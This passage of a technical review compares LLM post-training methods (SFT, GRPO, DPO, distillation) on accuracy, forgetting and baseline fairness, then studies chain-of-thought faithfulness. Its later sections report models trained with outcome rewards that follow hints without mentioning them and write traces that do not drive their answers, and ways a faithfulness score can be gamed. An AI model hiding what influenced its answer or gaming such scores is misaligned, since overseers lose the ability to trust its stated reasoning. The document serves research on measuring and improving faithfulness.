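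For comparison, they had the model rewrite the correct answers from the same exploration as self-contained solutions, then trained it on those with SFT. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 84.1% before training, 76.9% after this SFT, 86.5% after GRPO and 91.9% after LEAF. Across all three tests, LEAF averaged 64.7% to GRPO's 63.1% and used 29% less compute.

The drop after SFT is striking because the model had written every solution itself. The researchers suggest that the solutions are off-policy for the student because the model wrote them in a context the student never sees. But their comparison also changes the loss. LEAF uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible token at each position, while SFT uses only one token. A teacher given feedback on earlier attempts may also favour steps that jump towards the answer, as may happen with STaR's hints.

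### Forgetting

Training on one task can make a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single task and measured the accuracy gained on that task and the average accuracy lost on the others. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the SFT responses. REINFORCE, an older reward-based method, here used the plain 0-or-1 reward without GRPO's normalization. The table shows the points gained on the trained task and lost on the others for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A negative loss in accuracy means a small gain.

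| Task | SFT, gain / loss | REINFORCE, gain / loss | GRPO, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern, losing 5.6 to 29.2 points after SFT and at most 2.9 after either reward-based method. Removing GRPO's KL penalty mostly made no difference. SFT on correct responses from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. But when the researchers sampled new responses at the start of each epoch, SFT reached similar accuracy on the task with little or no forgetting.

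In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues varied both the loss and the source of the data while training Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce trained on the model's own samples, while SFT and SimPO, a contrastive loss without a reference model, trained on outside data. Only GRPO and SimPO learned from wrong responses. The two on-policy methods retained earlier abilities about equally well, and better than the two offline methods. This contradicts the idea that reward-based training causes less forgetting because it penalizes failures.

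They explain the result by how far training moves the model from its original state. A model already gives its own correct samples a reasonable probability, so making them more likely requires only a small change. In a toy task with images of digits, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task closely predicted forgetting (R² = 0.96). The relationship was weaker with language models (R² = 0.71), and Chen and colleagues found that it did not always hold in their experiments.

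If distance is the cause, SFT should also avoid forgetting when its examples are close enough to the model. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a reward-trained model also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. On-policy training therefore seems to be only one way to keep the changes small.

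On-policy distillation can restore abilities that a model lost in earlier training. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data, and its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher raised that score to 83%, while the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

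### Reweighting the tokens of SFT

Generating fresh samples takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to get the same benefits from fixed traces by changing the SFT loss. They start from an equivalence, which *GFT* (2026) explains, between SFT on an expert's trace y\* and on-policy training where the reward is 1 for an exact copy of y\* and 0 for everything else, multiplied by 1/π(y\* | x). The less likely the model was to write the trace, the larger the multiplier, which can make training unstable and push the model far from where it started.

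DFT, the method in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), counters this by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. The push on a token's score falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if its probability is 0.5, and from 0.99 to about 0.01 if its probability is 0.01. A related method, iw-SFT, instead weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under a reference model, according to the loss given in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025).

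Training less strongly on unlikely tokens protects what the model already knows, but those tokens also contain most of what it could learn from an expert's trace. Yu and colleagues point out in their survey that probability alone can't distinguish a hard reasoning step from noise. Some of the methods they review train only on the tokens with the highest loss, while another trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

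Reweighting also can't change the text that comes before each token. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes that the model still predicts from the expert's earlier steps, so exposure bias remains. In tests for *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026), none of the improved SFT losses fully prevented forgetting when the data were far from the model's own distribution. Rewriting the data to resemble the model's output reduced forgetting.

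### Results that the source of the samples doesn't explain

The loss seems to matter even when the source of the samples is the same. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GRPO and REINFORCE both used fresh samples, but GRPO gained 60.4 points on Countdown and REINFORCE gained 7.5. Their expected gradients for a single question point in the same direction, so the difference probably comes from noise, the size of the updates, and how much weight hard questions get, which are all properties of the loss.

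*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection sampling on a counting task, using Qwen3-4B-Base and the same 73 questions. With samples taken once from the base model, rejection sampling scored 66.9%, no better than the base model's 67.3%, while GRPO scored 77.8%. Three rounds of rejection sampling, each with new samples, reached 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO. The rest could come from GRPO's penalty on failures, but GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate and drew more samples. Chaudhry notes that other researchers found that rejection sampling comes close to GRPO when it uses new samples at every iteration.

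The loss or the task also seems to affect how stale the samples can be. DPO worked well with new samples every 100 steps, while SFT for shorter responses lost accuracy with new samples every 50. Yao and colleagues argue in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that even updates like GRPO's can use off-policy traces if developers limit how far each update moves the model and choose the data carefully.

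The largest difficulty is that training on off-policy traces often gives better results. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat its reward-trained counterpart by 26 points on AIME 2024, although it learned only from another model's traces. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT on a carefully mixed data set can generalize better than reinforcement learning with the same sampling budget, and links this to better coverage of rare solution methods. Training on a model's own fresh samples seems to help it keep its abilities and use them reliably, but it can't teach the model a method that it never tries.

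A larger crossed experiment could separate these effects. *RL's Razor* ran one on a single task, with offline data that were stale and written by others. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same questions, using three losses (SFT on correct traces, DPO, and GRPO's advantage-weighted loss) and traces from four sources: a stronger model, the starting model, the current model refreshed every 100 steps, and the current model refreshed at every step. Each source would supply the same number of right and wrong traces, and each of the 12 combinations would get the same amount of tuning. They would measure accuracy, pass@k and forgetting, and have people check the steps behind a sample of right answers, which none of the comparisons in this section did.

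If all three losses gave similar results on samples from the same source, the choice of loss would matter little. If GRPO stayed well ahead of SFT even when both trained on new samples at every step, its loss would explain part of its advantage. A further run on the stronger model's traces, paraphrased by the starting model, would show whether the original traces cause forgetting because of their unfamiliar wording or their new methods.

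## Were the baselines tested fairly, and is it better to combine the methods?

A new method can appear to beat SFT simply because researchers compared it with a poor SFT baseline. Ren and colleagues had already shown, for example, that SFT looks much worse when it stops early than when it continues. In 2026, two other teams used better SFT baselines to repeat comparisons from earlier papers, and both found that SFT followed by reward-based training outperformed the newer methods in mathematics.

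### A missing baseline

Textbooks and worked solutions are plentiful, but they leave out the attempts and checks that long reasoning traces contain. Next-chunk reasoning is a reward-based way to train on such texts. The model reads the start of a solution, writes some reasoning, predicts the next token or sentence, and receives a reward if the prediction matches the text. Several such methods beat SFT on the same texts, according to their developers.

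Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, objected that SFT on short solutions alone is a weak baseline, because it disrupts the model's tendency to reason at length. They also tested SFT on a mix of short solutions and long traces, an obvious alternative that the earlier papers had left out. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 421,000 short solutions and 152,000 long traces, then gave every version the same GRPO training. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of competition problems.

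| Training before GRPO | Before GRPO (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on long traces only | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| SFT on long traces, then next-token reasoning | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| SFT on long traces, then next-sentence reasoning | 51.2 | 63.6 |
| SFT on short solutions, then on long traces | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| SFT on both, mixed | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Mixed SFT also scored highest on three broader tests of science and general knowledge. The next-chunk methods used more than 60 times as many GPU-hours as SFT on the same short solutions.

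The order of the data mattered more than the choice between SFT and rewards. Training on the short solutions first and the long traces second gave a final score nearly 16 points lower than mixing them. On 100 problems from the short-solution set, the model trained in sequence was right 59% of the time after GRPO, compared with 69% for the mixed one, so training on the long traces had probably overwritten some of what the model learned from the short solutions.

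Next-chunk training is slow and covers far less text, which could have explained its lower score. To test this, Tang and colleagues added it after mixed SFT, when the model had already seen all the text, and the final scores fell slightly. They also found that, without any reasoning, the model correctly predicted nearly half of the tokens that the next-token method selects as hard. During training, the model's traces shrank to a few short templates.

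Next-chunk training still scored about five points higher than training on long traces alone, so the model does learn something from the short solutions. Tang and colleagues tried only one mixing ratio and trained only on mathematics.

### SRFT: both losses at once

Single-stage methods apply SFT and rewards together instead of in sequence, so that the model can learn from a teacher's trace on a question it always fails while it practises on the others. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, add up four terms in each update:

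1. An SFT term raises the probability of a trace from DeepSeek-R1, with weight 0.5e<sup>−H</sup>.
2. A reward-based term treats the same trace as one more attempt in a GRPO group.
3. A third term raises the probability of the model's own correct attempts, with weight 0.1e<sup>H</sup>.
4. A fourth lowers the probability of its wrong attempts.

H is the policy's entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of every next token and grows as its probabilities spread out. As H rises from 0 to 1, the weight on copying the teacher falls from 0.5 to 0.18, and the weight on the model's own successes rises from 0.1 to 0.27. Copying less when the model is uncertain limits the disruption from unfamiliar text. As the model becomes more certain, the weaker push towards its own successes slows its drift towards a single way of answering.

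The second term helps most when every attempt fails. If eight attempts earn 0 and R1's trace earns 1, the trace's advantage is +2.83, whereas ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from the question.

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 problems. They report average scores on five mathematics tests of 54.3% for SFT, 54.5% for SFT followed by GRPO, and 59.1% for SRFT. The 0.2-point gain from adding GRPO to SFT is suspiciously small.

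### Two bugs in the training software

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) examined SRFT and four other single-stage methods that use the same training problems. They traced several of the weak SFT baselines in the papers on these methods to two bugs in widely used training software.

The more harmful bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A batch of long traces rarely fits in a GPU's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and makes one update. To save more GPU memory, developers can keep the optimizer, the part that computes the update, in the computer's main memory. With that setting, DeepSpeed copied over only the first micro-batch's gradient. If a batch had eight micro-batches, seven eighths of the examples had no effect on the update, and DeepSpeed showed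 no error message. The bug entered the code in September 2024.

The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the SFT loss. The loss should be the mean over all response tokens, but OpenRLHF took the mean within each mini-batch and then averaged those means. Suppose one mini-batch has 1,000 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0 and another has 9,000 with a mean loss of 0.5. The correct mean is 0.55, but OpenRLHF would compute 0.75, because each token in the small mini-batch counts nine times as much as one in the large mini-batch.

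With both bugs, SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3% over six tests. Fixing only the averaging raised this to 49.1%, fixing only the optimizer to 53.4%, and fixing both to 54.0%. SFT in verl, an independent framework, scored 53.8%, which is good evidence that the fixes were correct. The single-stage methods ran in verl, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baselines.

Limozin and colleagues then compared the five methods with corrected SFT, both alone and with 500 steps of GRPO. The averages below cover six mathematics tests for Qwen and five for Llama.

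| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |

The difference is largest for Llama, which was pretrained on less mathematics. After SFT, it started GRPO at about 60% of the possible reward. Under LUFFY and ReLIFT, its reward never rose above 30%, so it learned little from most of its attempts.

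Limozin and colleagues re-ran only SRFT's SFT baseline and took SRFT's own scores from Fu's paper. The baseline was weak because of its settings, not the bugs. Fu's team had used a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers and a batch twice as large. On the tests used to measure the bugs, SFT scored 48.3% with those settings and 53.8% with the other papers' settings, which reduced SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT's reported average of 62.5% is still higher than the 59.9% for SFT followed by GRPO.

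The new comparison isn't perfectly even either. By the paper's formula, SFT plus 500 steps of GRPO takes about twice as much computation as LUFFY. A shorter run with 50 steps is the fairer comparison, and it still averaged 55.6% with Qwen while using about half as much computation as LUFFY. Limozin and colleagues also leave open whether a single-stage method would help if it started from a well-trained SFT model, which none of the five papers tested.

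### What each stage adds

To separate the effects of the two stages, researchers need four versions of one model: untrained, SFT only, reward only, and both. *TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) reports all four for an agent that queries a database to find out why a simulated advertising campaign's results changed. The agent must choose among 12 explanations, including that nothing happened, and sometimes also name the affected group of customers or devices. The simulator created each problem by introducing a known cause, so a program can check the answer.

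Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 1,200 successful investigations for SFT, sometimes with hints that the researchers later removed. Reward-based training used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 4,472 problems. The table shows proportions on 235 new problems.

| Training | Fully correct | Fully correct at least once in five tries | Correct when nothing happened | Readable final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 0.370 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
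| Reward only | 0.434 | 0.711 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| SFT only | 0.637 | 0.762 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| SFT, then reward | 0.757 | 0.851 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The reward stage raised the untrained model's score by 0.275 but the SFT model's by only 0.120, so the two stages partly teach the same things, including the answer format. The reward-only model failed to give a readable answer in about a third of its attempts. Of its readable answers, 64% were fully correct, about the same as for the SFT model, although the problems it answered readably may have been easier.

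The result also depended on how the reward was designed. In one version, an answer with the right cause but only one of two required attributes earned 75% of the credit for a complete diagnosis. With this reward, reward-based training after SFT lowered the score from 0.637 to 0.596. The score rose to 0.757 only after the researchers added a bonus for complete answers. Even then, the model became worse at recognizing when nothing had happened, though only 20 test problems were of this kind.

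Sun and colleagues did not test SFT on the additional 4,472 problems, so part of the last gain may come from more data. As in the DeepSeek comparison, the SFT data came from a much stronger model.

### The best SFT model may be a poor start

If reward-based training comes last, the SFT stage should produce a model that can still improve. Suppose one model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 50%, but it learns nothing from GRPO because the attempts in each group are either all right or all wrong. Another model solves each question 30% of the time. With eight attempts per group, 94% of its groups contain both right and wrong attempts, so it can learn from them and overtake the first model.

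Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models for *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* and found that higher accuracy after SFT was sometimes followed by a worse result after RL. For example, eight epochs of SFT gave higher accuracy than two but a worse result after GRPO. Training on the shortest examples also raised accuracy quickly but left less room for improvement. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy.

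Pass@64 predicted Llama's final accuracy much better than pass@1 did. When Kang and colleagues varied the amount and repetition of the SFT data, the rank correlation with final accuracy was 0.95 for pass@64, 0.94 for the loss on held-out traces, and 0.75 for pass@1. Tang's mixed SFT model would not necessarily have stood out on either pass@64 or held-out loss. Its low starting score came mostly from inconsistent formatting, which GRPO quickly corrected.

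Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, give a different explanation for these reversals. A teacher's trace may contain a step that pays off only if the student continues as the teacher did. If the student would almost never write that continuation, learning the step leads it into situations it can't handle. Their method, PEAR, multiplies each token's SFT loss by

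G<sub>t</sub> = γ<sup>T−t</sup> ∏<sub>j>t</sub> π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>j</sub>) / π<sub>β</sub>(y<sub>j</sub>)

where π<sub>β</sub> is the model that wrote the trace, T is the trace's length, γ is a constant just below 1, and each probability depends on the preceding text. A token counts less if the student is unlikely to write what follows it. (The researchers limit the ratios so that the product doesn't become extreme.) On logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 15.0% with GRPO alone, 53.3% with ordinary SFT first and 61.7% with PEAR first. Weighting each token only by its own ratio lowered final accuracy in mathematics from 36% to 30%.

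The largest gains in the PEAR paper call for more caution, because the training probably made the model worse, with or without PEAR. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 1% on AIME 2024 after ordinary SFT and GRPO, and 14% after PEAR and GRPO. DeepSeek had measured 28.9% for the same model before any of this training. Different limits on response length may account for some of the drop.

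Other researchers report similar trade-offs. *PriFT* (2026) found that DFT, which gives less weight to unlikely tokens, produced a better SFT model than the ordinary loss, but that model gained less from reward-based training. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), the last SFT checkpoint was a noticeably worse starting point than an earlier one, which the paper attributes to a loss of variety in the model's answers.

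More SFT isn't always harmful, though. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models with too little SFT gained little from rewards, and models that fitted their SFT data very closely could still improve. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found no significant correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO, yet every kind of SFT tested beat GRPO alone. Even eight corrupted examples that taught only the form of an answer helped. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that rewards for an agent calling tools over several turns fell to nearly zero without SFT and rose steadily with it.

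SFT seems most useful when a model can't yet produce attempts that a program can score. It can harm a model that already reasons well. In Kang's experiments, SFT made Qwen3-4B-Base much more accurate, but the model's final accuracy after GRPO fell as SFT repeated the data for more epochs.

### What a fair comparison must match

These cases suggest five requirements:

- **Data:** Each method should have the same questions and texts, and the same access to a stronger model's traces. The SFT baseline should use them in the best arrangement the researchers can find.
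- **Compute:** The total should include the SFT stage, every sampled attempt and the teacher's work in writing traces.
- **Tuning:** Researchers should search as hard for good settings for the baseline as for the new method, including the learning rate, the number of epochs and the design of any reward. Running the baseline in a second framework can reveal silent bugs.
- **Starting model:** Every run should begin from the same model, and the results should include that model's own score. At least two model families are needed, since the gaps for Qwen and Llama were so different.
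- **Sampling:** The number of attempts, randomness, length limit and prompt format should match, and each method needs several training runs. If reward-based training will follow, researchers should compare SFT methods again after that stage.

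## Which training yields traces that the answer depends on and that report it truthfully?

Even a fair comparison of accuracy doesn't show whether the answer depended on the trace. A model can solve more problems while its written steps stop affecting its answers, and it can write careful steps that omit the hint it followed. Several teams have trained models specifically to avoid these faults, but they disagree about which method works best. Much of the disagreement arises because their tests measure different things.

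### Causal importance and sufficiency

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues turn their tests of dependence and checkability into two scores. Let T be the number of tokens in the trace, p<sub>k</sub> the probability of the model's answer when they cut the trace short after k tokens, and p<sub>T</sub> its probability after the whole trace. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

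CIR = (1/T) Σ<sub>k=1…T</sub> JS(p<sub>k</sub>, p<sub>T</sub>)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is 0 when they are equal and 1 bit when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose that after the full trace the model gives £16 a probability of 0.95. If the probability was 0.95 from the first word onward, CIR is 0. If it stayed at 0.05 for the first half of the trace and then jumped to 0.95, every cut in the first half contributes 0.71 and CIR is 0.36. If the jump came nine tenths of the way through, CIR is 0.64. A trace in which the model finds the answer halfway through and spends the rest checking it therefore scores lower than one in which the model finds the answer only near the end, although checking is often worth doing.

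Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures checkability. It is 1 if a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, gets the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together, and 0 otherwise. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a newer model hardly changed the scores.

Neither score depends on whether the steps are right. With its answer deleted, the lucky Trace B still contains "12 + 4", which gives 16 with or without the question. The wrong Trace C likewise gives 48 in both cases. Both traces would get the maximum sufficiency score, and both could have a high CIR if the model relied on them.

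### Forty tasks with an outcome reward

Yu and colleagues used GRPO with an outcome reward to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. They chose tasks that the model could already do some of the time. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so on those tasks the model had nearly settled on its answer before it wrote the first step. In the most extreme case, by the end of training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from the prompt.

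Many of these tasks probably don't need a trace. The researchers also trained copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning model ended with low CIR and low SR, direct answering did about as well, finishing five points ahead on average. On tasks where either score ended high, the reasoning model finished 18 points ahead. An outcome reward doesn't give the model an incentive to keep using a trace it doesn't need.

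Traces improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The result was similar on the hardest MATH problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. So outcome rewards don't always cause the decline, which seems to occur on tasks that the model can learn without working through the steps.

Higher scores don't guarantee sound steps, though. One MATH problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|, which is a tilted square with an area of 4.5. Yu and colleagues print the trained model's solution as an example of its longer, clearer traces, but the solution treats the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. A verifier that followed those steps would still reach the correct answer.

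### Hints that go unmentioned

To study truthful reporting, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, used the same kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems without hints, and tested it on questions with wrong hints. As training went on, a smaller share of the responses that followed a hint mentioned it.

In another experiment, a small Gemma model was trained on arithmetic questions that each came with a hint, and the hints were right 75% of the time. The model learned to follow the hints, including wrong ones, and rarely mentioned them. The reward encourages this, because following every hint earns a reward three times in four, whether or not the trace mentions the hint.

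Jia and colleagues then changed the weight update but not the reward. The model computes everything as before, but only the tokens of the trace contribute directly to the update. This makes it harder for the model to learn a shortcut from the question to the answer. With this change, about 90% of the hint-following responses in the first experiment reflected the hint in some way, and accuracy without hints stayed the same. The change made the hints' influence visible, but the model still followed wrong hints about as often as before.

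### A few expert traces before the reward

Low scores could also mean that the model doesn't know how to write a useful trace for the task. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero. They used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write step-by-step solutions, fine-tuned the small model on these traces with the answers left out of the loss, and then ran GRPO as before. The table gives the approximate final scores.

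| Expert traces used for SFT | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Final accuracy also rose, from about 30% without SFT to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This is good evidence that the model used the new steps to reach its answers, since steps it didn't use wouldn't have helped it solve more puzzles. Both scores kept rising during GRPO, so the outcome reward strengthened traces that were already useful. Across the original 40 tasks, a task's scores before training also partly predicted its scores afterwards. Uesato and colleagues had found a similar benefit for the correctness of steps, with fewer trace errors when SFT came before training with a final-answer reward.

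The gain in SR is less surprising than the gain in CIR, because o3-mini was prompted to write steps that a verifier could follow to the same answer, which is nearly the definition of SR. SFT on ordinary solutions might raise SR less.

### Rewarding the two scores

Expert traces aren't always available, so Yu and colleagues also added each score to the reward in separate runs:

reward = outcome reward + α · SR, or reward = outcome reward + β · CIR

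Rewarding either score generally raised the other as well, and accuracy stayed close to that of training with the outcome reward alone. A weight of 1 worked best for both. To save computation, CIR was estimated from ten cuts instead of one at every token. The extra reward didn't help with tasks that the model could hardly do at the start, because the reward contains no information about how to solve them.

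A model could raise its SR by copying the question into the trace. The verifier would then have the question both times, so its two answers would agree. The researchers checked for this by computing a stricter score after also deleting any paraphrase of the question. The stricter score rose too, so copying can't explain the whole gain.

CIR has a different loophole, since delaying the decisive step raises the score even if the reasoning is otherwise the same, as in the example where the jump comes late. Some of the printed traces also show that a higher score can come with poor reasoning. One puzzle asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the CIR reward, the model filled two lists with arbitrary-looking numbers and answered 557. After training with the SR reward, it calculated that both possible patterns needed 10 swaps but then answered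 −1.

### SFT and DPO on the same preferred traces

Contrastive training for faithfulness goes back at least to FRODO (Paul et al., 2024), which trains a model to prefer correct reasoning chains to counterfactual ones. More recent methods choose the pairs of chains by measuring faithfulness directly.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such pairs to compare DPO with SFT. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters wrote several traces for each question in two multiple-choice tests, one of science and one of logic. A faithfulness metric ranked the traces. SFT used only the highest-ranked trace, while DPO paired it with the lowest-ranked one, so both methods learned from the same good examples.

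The researchers used six metrics:

- Four of them alter the trace, by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing part of it, and measure how much the probability of the answer changes.
- Another compares which words of the question influence the trace with which words influence the answer.
- The last removes the knowledge behind a step from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes.

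Averaged over all metrics, DPO raised scores by 0.020 and SFT by 0.013. Most scores run from −1 to 1, so both gains are small. The gap was widest for Llama-3.1-8B on the logic test, where SFT did so badly that the researchers left it out of one of their summaries. That case may account for much of DPO's lead. On the science test, SFT improved accuracy slightly more than DPO did.

Improving one metric can also worsen another. When Sun and colleagues trained models to do well on the added-mistake metric, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. A faithful answer should change when the trace contains a new mistake and stay the same when only the wording changes. A model that becomes more sensitive to everything in its trace therefore does better on added mistakes but worse on paraphrasing. Training on the metric based on removing knowledge from the weights transferred best, and it improved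 scores on the trace-altering metrics in most cases.

An extra experiment suggests that the methods can achieve more than these runs showed. The researchers trained one copy of Llama on the cut-short metric and another on the filler metric, then added their weight changes together. The cut-short score was 0.12 before training, 0.15 after training on that metric alone and 0.38 in the merged model. Since the individual runs achieved so little of the possible gain, the 0.007 difference between DPO and SFT is weak evidence of which would do better after longer training.

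### Comparing the trace with the model's internal state

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared rejection sampling, DPO and GRPO. They gave each response two yes-or-no labels, one for whether the trace shows a certain strategy and one for whether the model used it internally. For the internal label, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations. Their score, CoT-Interpretability Alignment (CIA), measures how well the two labels agree by averaging two F1 scores, one for responses that use the strategy and one for those that don't.

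They tested three kinds of question:

- **Two-hop questions** ask, for example, for the mother of someone's spouse. The probe detects whether the model has the spouse in mind.
- **Hint questions** are multiple-choice questions with a misleading suggestion. The probe detects whether the suggestion affected the answer.
- **Multiplications** of two-digit numbers require the model to write out two partial products and add them. The probe detects whether the total really came from them.

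To train this probe for multiplication, the researchers changed one partial product while the model was writing and checked whether the total changed to match. The table gives CIA averaged over three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

| Training | Two-hop questions | Hint questions | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| DPO | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
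| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

GRPO came last in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, but the comparison was uneven. Hong and colleagues mostly used fixed settings and searched for better GRPO settings only on multiplication. GRPO still came last on that task, so poor tuning may not fully explain its low ranking.

The methods also selected traces by different rules. Rejection sampling kept every response whose two labels agreed, even if the answer was wrong. DPO and GRPO used a reward that gave one point for a right answer and one for agreement, so a faithful response with a wrong answer earned the same as an unfaithful one with a right answer. DPO dropped such ties. On the two-hop questions, the models were right only 20% to 33% of the time, so rejection sampling could learn from many faithful responses with wrong answers, which earned only one point under the other methods'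 reward. Its large lead on these questions may come from the selection rule rather than the loss.

### Changing the report or changing the reasoning

A higher CIA can mean that the model reports its reasoning better or that it reasons differently. In multiplication, the reasoning changed. Hong and colleagues took responses that had become more faithful and replaced their partial products with wrong values. This changed the model's output in 29% of cases before training and 72% after. Choosing only the improved responses exaggerates the difference, but the researchers also found a smaller difference across the whole test set.

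On the other two tasks, such interventions had about the same effect before and after training, so the researchers conclude that only the reports changed. For Qwen3-8B on the hint questions, the most common improvement was that the model stopped mentioning hints that hadn't influenced it. This gain is doubtful because the judge of the traces counted any sign that the model was aware of the hint. If a trace openly considered the hint and rejected it, the judge would answer "yes", while the probe would correctly find no influence. This honest trace would be scored as unfaithful, so training on the score discourages it.

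The probe may also become less accurate as the model changes. When Hong and colleagues switched Qwen3-8B to long reasoning, the old hint probe's accuracy dropped sharply and they had to train a new one. For the main results, they checked the gains with a different tool on each task, and those scores also rose, usually least with GRPO.

### When GRPO beat DPO

Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, found the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K problems. GRPO did better than DPO on the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but worse on the one with 3 billion. The largest GRPO model scored 0.491 for faithfulness and 0.748 for reasoning quality, compared with 0.314 and 0.576 for DPO.

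The faithfulness score measures whether the model's reasoning logically implies a reference solution, and the quality score is a larger language model's rating of coherence and correctness. Both compare the trace with good reasoning in general, not with what the model did. If a model already has the answer, £16, before it writes Trace A and doesn't use the trace to reach it, the trace still scores well on both. If a model adds pens to pounds and accurately reports this in Trace B, the trace scores badly. The GRPO rewards covered the answer, the numbers and the format, but not faithfulness.

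The two methods also used different training data. DPO used about 1,200 ready-made preference pairs for three epochs, while GRPO used a similar number of ordinary questions for one epoch, with the model generating its own attempts. The test had only 200 questions, so the difference in accuracy between the two largest models, 75.5% against 74.0%, is three questions. Mohammadi and colleagues used the same settings for all sizes, and both 3-billion-parameter models did far worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones. The GRPO version answered only 5.5% correctly. They attribute this to unsuitable settings, which makes it hard to trust the ranking at the other sizes. They also report no scores for the untrained models, so their results don't show whether either method improved the models.

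### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write traces from which a reader can predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. If a friend's note led the model to answer £16 and it would otherwise have answered £48, a truthful trace should let a reader work that out. Their main version works like this:

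1. The model answers each question with a cue, such as the friend's opinion, and again without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace written with the cue and predicts the answer without it. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own trace to state the influence of the cue. It tries up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
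4. Training makes the faithful traces more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

For a faithful trace y<sub>+</sub> and an unfaithful one y<sub>−</sub>, the loss is essentially

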